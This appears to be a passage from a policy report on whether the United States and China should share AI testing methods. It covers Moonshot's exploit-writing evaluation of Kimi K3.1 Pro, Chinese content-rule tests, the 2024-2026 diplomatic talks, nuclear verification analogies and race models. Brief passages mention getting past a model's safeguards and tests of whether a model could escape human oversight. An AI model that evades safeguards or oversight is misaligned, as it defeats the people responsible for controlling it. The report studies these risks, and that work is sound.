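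*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which Moonshot gave the model the source code and compiled program for software with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint. The model had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose, with the usual defences switched on. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

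The removal took back only 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the score would otherwise have gained from one model to the next. However, the score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which hides part of the removal's effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% would mean that a single attempt succeeded 54% of the time (1 − 0.46³ ≈ 0.90), a score of 81% would mean 43%, and K3's 33% would mean about 13%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but on any reading the released model was far better at writing exploits than K3.

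Moonshot published the finding and kept the test private, whereas governments usually propose sharing tests with each other and withholding findings. Outsiders could test the released model once its weights were public, but they can't repeat the comparison without the version that Moonshot trained on the cyberattack material. Maier calls such a comparison rare and suggests asking other developers for one.

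Other Chinese developers have disclosed less, or different things. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score and let selected security firms evaluate the model before it released the weights. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's peer-reviewed article on R1 for a qualitative warning that if someone gets past a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes its harmful advice more practical, and that further fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards. The hacking scores for Alibaba's Qwen models in the table above came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, not Alibaba.

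Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with American models. The company doesn't want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and it judged that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Tse and colleagues propose a similar rule for all open-weight releases. Under their rule, a model that exceeds the best closed ones would get the most thorough testing, including an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a light check.

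Rules like these depend on findings about American models. A Chinese developer can test those models only with their safeguards on, so refusals will hide some of their capabilities and make the frontier look closer than it is. This error errs toward caution, since it may lead the developer to test its own model more thoroughly than the rule requires.

### Content rules

Chinese law also requires a kind of test with no counterpart in the United States or Britain. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to assess what the chatbot says and file the result with the Cyberspace Administration. A 2024 standard, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples have to be acceptable. The chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden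 list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list.

These tests measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, not what it is capable of. They also have exact pass marks, which the red and yellow lines mostly lack. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the same standard as evidence of agreement between the two countries, because it also requires developers to disclose some information about their models. Shared vocabulary can therefore make documents with very different purposes look alike.

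CAISI counts the Chinese Communist Party talking points in a model's answers, so an answer that helps a model pass a Chinese evaluation can count against it in CAISI's. The two governments would find it very hard to agree on a general safety benchmark that included political questions, but this problem doesn't arise with a technical test, such as whether a model can crash a browser.

Chinese officials acknowledge gaps in their own testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration said that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Another expert described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. CAICT (中国信息通信研究院) also noted in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026)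 that safety testing was getting harder. Western institutes have many of the same problems, and the two sides could exchange notes on backdoors or poisoned data without revealing their models' test scores.

### How the methods spread

Most of the convergence seems to come from open publication. Shanghai AI Laboratory could download Inspect and Cybench without asking permission. Most of its tests of general ability were also Western and public, including OpenAI's HumanEval for programming. Moonshot ran most of its own evaluations of K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents. Tse and colleagues cite one UK AISI blog post eight times in their section on reducing risk.

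The timing supports this explanation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* came out in the middle of a gap in official US-China talks on AI risks, which lasted from May 2024 to May 2026 according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Deliberate contact also played some part. Concordia AI held workshops on open-weight models in Paris and Shanghai in 2026, the second with the American research group FAR.AI, and Western researchers commented on a draft of the framework. These contacts may have improved the advice, but they came after Chinese testers had adopted the Western tools.

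If Chinese and Western methods converged mainly through publication, formally sharing material that is already public would add little. The United States could also unintentionally slow the spread of good methods by publishing less. The US centre has reportedly stopped publishing its research, which leaves Chinese testers with no easy way to learn from it.

Further sharing would be most useful in elicitation, where the Chinese reports look weakest. A tester who stops a model too early may wrongly tell its developer that it is safe to release. Elicitation is also the subject that Guest and Williams were most reluctant to discuss with a rival. But Shanghai AI Laboratory could fix its weak elicitation without a secret technique, by using a larger budget, more runs and a margin of error, all of which NIST, UK AISI and the Network have publicly recommended.

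So far, most of the shared methods have come from the West, which may limit how far China will accept them. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, favours exchanging methods for evaluating models but says China wouldn't accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Western testers could start by borrowing Chinese tests, such as the Shanghai scenarios in which a model has to get past a network's defences.

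## Whether sharing methods alone builds trust between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments can already read most of each other's published test methods, so an official exchange has to offer more than documents. Its supporters hope that discussions about testing AI models will show each government how seriously the other takes the dangers, even if neither shares any scores.

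### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, as Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

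On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry said the September trade consultations had included the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

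Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments announced a thin one. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round of talks in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's announcement doesn't mention testing. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

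The plan to discuss testing comes from Bessent, who said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described an exchange of methods and did not offer to share results. A week later the talks were still due, and public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

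Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither a separate round of the dialogue nor an exchange on testing.

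It is therefore unclear whether the November round took place. Officials may have held it without announcing it, delayed it, or treated the leaders' meeting as the round. There is good evidence that Washington intended to exchange testing methods, but none that it has done so. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What people want from the talks

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI systems safer in its own interest, whatever the other does, and share some of what it learned. He thinks ways to test for dangerous new abilities would be among the most valuable things to share.

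Sheehan wants the two governments to gain confidence in each other's understanding of the technology and its risks, rather than in each other's intentions. He doesn't expect them to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't just believe them, but they can often tell from a long technical conversation whether someone has thought hard about the problem.

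Like RAND, he accepts that a test can help someone build the ability it measures. His rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is probably worth sharing even with an adversary. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure either percentage for a new elicitation method, so officials would have to rely on judgement in the cases that matter most.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want the governments to exchange testing protocols and red-teaming techniques, and to keep bargaining out of the talks. Their starting agenda covers hacking, weapons and reliability failures, and excludes chip controls and access to American models. They cite two people who hope for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks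 the two governments could define red lines and a way to manage crises.

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar who objects to frameworks that the United States writes alone, wants a reciprocal exchange that includes evaluation methods. Singer wants testing to come first on the agenda, but says neither country should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data or share the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. Both are part of the method, so even a supporter of sharing methods would withhold some of what they involve.

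*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials value the talks because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say less. Guest and Williams warned about this kind of disclosure from the perspective of the disclosing country.

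The choice of delegates also matters. The Asia Society, a New York non-profit, notes in its roadmap for the dialogue that the people who know about testing often lack authority. Engineers may have an excellent discussion without the power to act on it, and senior officials may not know enough to ask revealing questions. MacCarthy and Schonander want both groups to attend, partly because of what happened in Geneva. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, who would add authority but not necessarily expertise.

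### Why a shared method may prove nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Such a message can still be useful, but it is evidence of the sender's intentions only if a sincere government is more likely to send it than an insincere one.

A government that receives a guide to confidence intervals from a rival can't tell from it whether the rival tests its models carefully and holds back dangerous ones. A government that does neither would also willingly share the guide, and might be more eager to, since it would get good publicity and perhaps a better guide in return.

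The guide also does not show that anyone uses it. The sender may not run the test, may run it with too little effort to find anything, or may get an alarming result and release the model anyway. To rule out the last possibility, a rival would need to know the result and what the government did about it. In September Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that even good American tests might not stop a release.

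The case for sharing methods to improve testing still holds. A Chinese laboratory that learns to give its agents enough computing time will get more accurate results even if no one in Washington believes them. But Sheehan also hopes that the talks will calm the race. In his view, leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume that it has none. To change that assumption, an exchange has to include some information about what the rival actually does.

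### Two replies

Supporters can answer that a shared method lets others check later claims. "We tested the model for hacking" is too vague to check, but a rival that reads "It completed one of ten attempts at this range, with 100 million tokens for each attempt" can repeat the test once it can get the model. A government or company that expects someone to repeat its test has a reason to be honest.

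American, British and Chinese testers have already used shared methods to check one another's work on GLM-5.2, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models because those are closed. Sharing methods would therefore expose Chinese developers to more checking than American developers, and a Chinese negotiator might ask for something more in return.

The checking also requires someone to reveal a finding. If a developer publishes a score and outsiders later reproduce it, they have good evidence that the developer ran the test, but a developer that publishes only its method gives them no claim about the model to reproduce. So this reply supports sharing methods now and findings later, rather than sharing methods alone.

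Sheehan replies that a good technical conversation is hard to fake. Someone who has run cyber tests can describe how an agent gets stuck in a loop or how a misnamed file ruins an attempt, but a person who has only read the instructions will struggle with follow-up questions.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could help. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China tests seriously. Its delegation has an 80% chance of answering the follow-up questions well if China does test seriously, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Good answers would raise the officials' estimate to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or 73%, and poor answers would lower it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.35), or 22%.

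That is much better than a guide that leaves the estimate at 50%. But UK AISI and the Network have published a great deal about what goes wrong in tests, so a delegation can prepare for the questions. If preparation lets the unserious country answer well 60% of the time, good answers raise the estimate only to 57%. The questions also measure the knowledge of the delegates, who may be excellent scientists with no say over what their country releases. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action.

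The most convincing answers come from experience with particular models. An expert who explains that a new model failed at step 20 because it misread a password file shows real knowledge but also discloses a finding. METR could judge Anthropic's safety claims because it had read some of the evidence behind them, and neither government is likely to give a rival that kind of access. The delegates could discuss old or open-weight models instead, but that would show only that they know how to test, not what they do with their newest systems.

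### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States shared the idea of permissive action links, the nuclear locks in RAND's example, without learning whether the Soviet Union used them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan.

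The Americans shared the purpose of the lock and the general principle, which was that nobody could set off the weapon without a code from higher authority. They kept the engineering details and the codes secret. The Soviet Union later fitted its own weapons with locks. It had other reasons to want firm central control, so it is hard to know how much the American disclosure contributed.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* why sharing was possible then and harder later. The early locks were simple enough that a competent engineer who had heard the idea could build one. Later locks were part of the weapon's internal design, so helping another country with them would have required much closer contact between scientists, who would have had to share practical knowledge that people rarely write down. It might also have revealed how American warheads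 worked. American officials declined to share the technology with China in the 1990s.

AI evaluation contains both kinds of knowledge. The advice to "give the agent more attempts and read the transcripts" is like the early lock, because a good laboratory can follow it without further help. A procedure for getting the most out of a particular model is more like the later locks, because it is hard to explain without describing the model.

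The sceptic's argument is weak when applied to the early locks. Washington didn't need to trust Moscow or inspect its missiles, because the Soviet leadership also wanted to stop a rogue officer from starting a war. The same reasoning supports sharing tests of whether a model could escape human oversight, as Guest and Williams suggested. The reasoning is weaker for tests of hacking ability, because a government may welcome the finding that its model can break into foreign networks.

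However, the locks are poor evidence that sharing a method builds trust. The Americans shared the idea because it would be useful even if trust never developed, and the arms race continued.

### Two explosions in 1988

Confidence did grow between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear testing, but this involved much more than sharing methods. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, the United States had still not ratified the treaty, mainly because of doubts about verification.

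Part of that dispute was about how to estimate the size, or yield, of a distant test from the seismic waves it produced. Waves travel more efficiently through the rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk than beneath Nevada, so an explosion there looks larger on a seismograph than an equal one in Nevada. If American officials corrected too little for this difference, they would see violations where there were none.

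The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb:

1. Engineers lower a long electrical cable into a hole near the explosive.
2. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so the cable gets shorter.
3. Equipment at the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their echoes from the crushed end. If a pulse travels at speed *v* and returns after time *t*, the remaining length is *vt*/2.
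4. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock wave, from which scientists calculate the yield.

The measurement has to be precise because, in the same rock, the distances and times in a shock wave grow with the cube root of the yield. A 150-kiloton explosion has a 50% larger yield than a 100-kiloton one, but those distances and times are only about 14% larger.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists took their equipment to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The governments also exchanged the yields of some earlier tests, which helped both sides correct their seismic estimates, but they kept the designs of the explosives secret. A later protocol included precautions to stop a visitor's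 cables from picking up other signals from the weapon.

The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990. The treaty came into force that December, so it went further than the Trilateral Initiative of the following decade. Some of the scientists who met at the test sites worked together on securing nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The experiment deserves only part of the credit. Relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, and in December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Some trust had to exist before either country would let the other's scientists drill holes beside its bombs. Still, the experiment settled whether the method worked and whether a host could protect its secrets while visitors used it.

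The governments shared a finding as well as a method. Each learned the yield of a particular explosion, but not how the bomb worked. In the closest AI equivalent, each country's testers would visit the other country, run an agreed hacking test on a model the host had chosen, and leave with the score but not the weights or transcripts.

A model's score on a hacking evaluation would be harder to interpret than a nuclear yield. The score depends on how much effort testers put into eliciting the model's abilities, while an explosion's yield is the same however hard inspectors work to measure it. A yield could also be compared with the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, but the United States and China have not agreed on a limit for hacking scores.

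### Whether it is safer to know who is ahead

The argument so far depends on the assumption that rivals would be better off knowing more about each other. Two mathematical models of technology races give different results on whether this is true.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams competing to build a powerful AI system. Each team's skill, *c*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other.

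Suppose there are two teams and both know that one leads by a gap of Δ. The team behind can win only by cutting its safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can discourage it from overtaking as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

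The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. If the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance.

If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*). If teams don't even know their own, both choose μ/(2*e*). (In both cases the maximum is again 1.) Averaging over all possible levels of skill gives these chances of disaster:

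| What the two teams know | μ = 2, *e* = 1 | μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Their own skill only | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. The first column fits that conclusion. In the second column, where skill varies less and the teams are less hostile, learning about the rival makes a disaster less likely. So even in their model, the warning against sharing findings doesn't hold for every race.

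The model also seems to imply that sharing methods is dangerous, but it omits the main reason for testing, which is to find a dangerous ability and then strengthen safeguards. A team in the model can reduce risk only by slowing down. When a team learns from a better test how good its own system is, it moves from the first row to the second, and the chance of disaster jumps. That jump is therefore a poor guide to what better evaluation methods would do.

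Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023) revisit the problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They keep the trade-off between safety and speed and compare the same three levels of knowledge, but in their model the team that performs best isn't certain to win. They vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

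They also find that teams cut corners when they learn that a rival is nearly level with them, but can be more careful when they learn that the gap is wide. The second effect generally outweighs the first, so openness tends to make the race safer.

Neither model settles whether the United States and China should exchange scores. Both leave out the dangers of disclosure that Guest and Williams describe, and both treat each country as a single competitor, although American companies also race one another.

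The later model does suggest that governments should decide whether to share results before they know them. Its benefit from openness is an average over all races, close or not. A government that waits for its results may disclose a comfortable lead and hide a narrow one, and its rival will learn to interpret silence as a sign of a narrow lead. To get the average benefit, both governments would have to commit in advance to exchanging results. Bessent's offer in November covered best practices for testing and included no such commitment.
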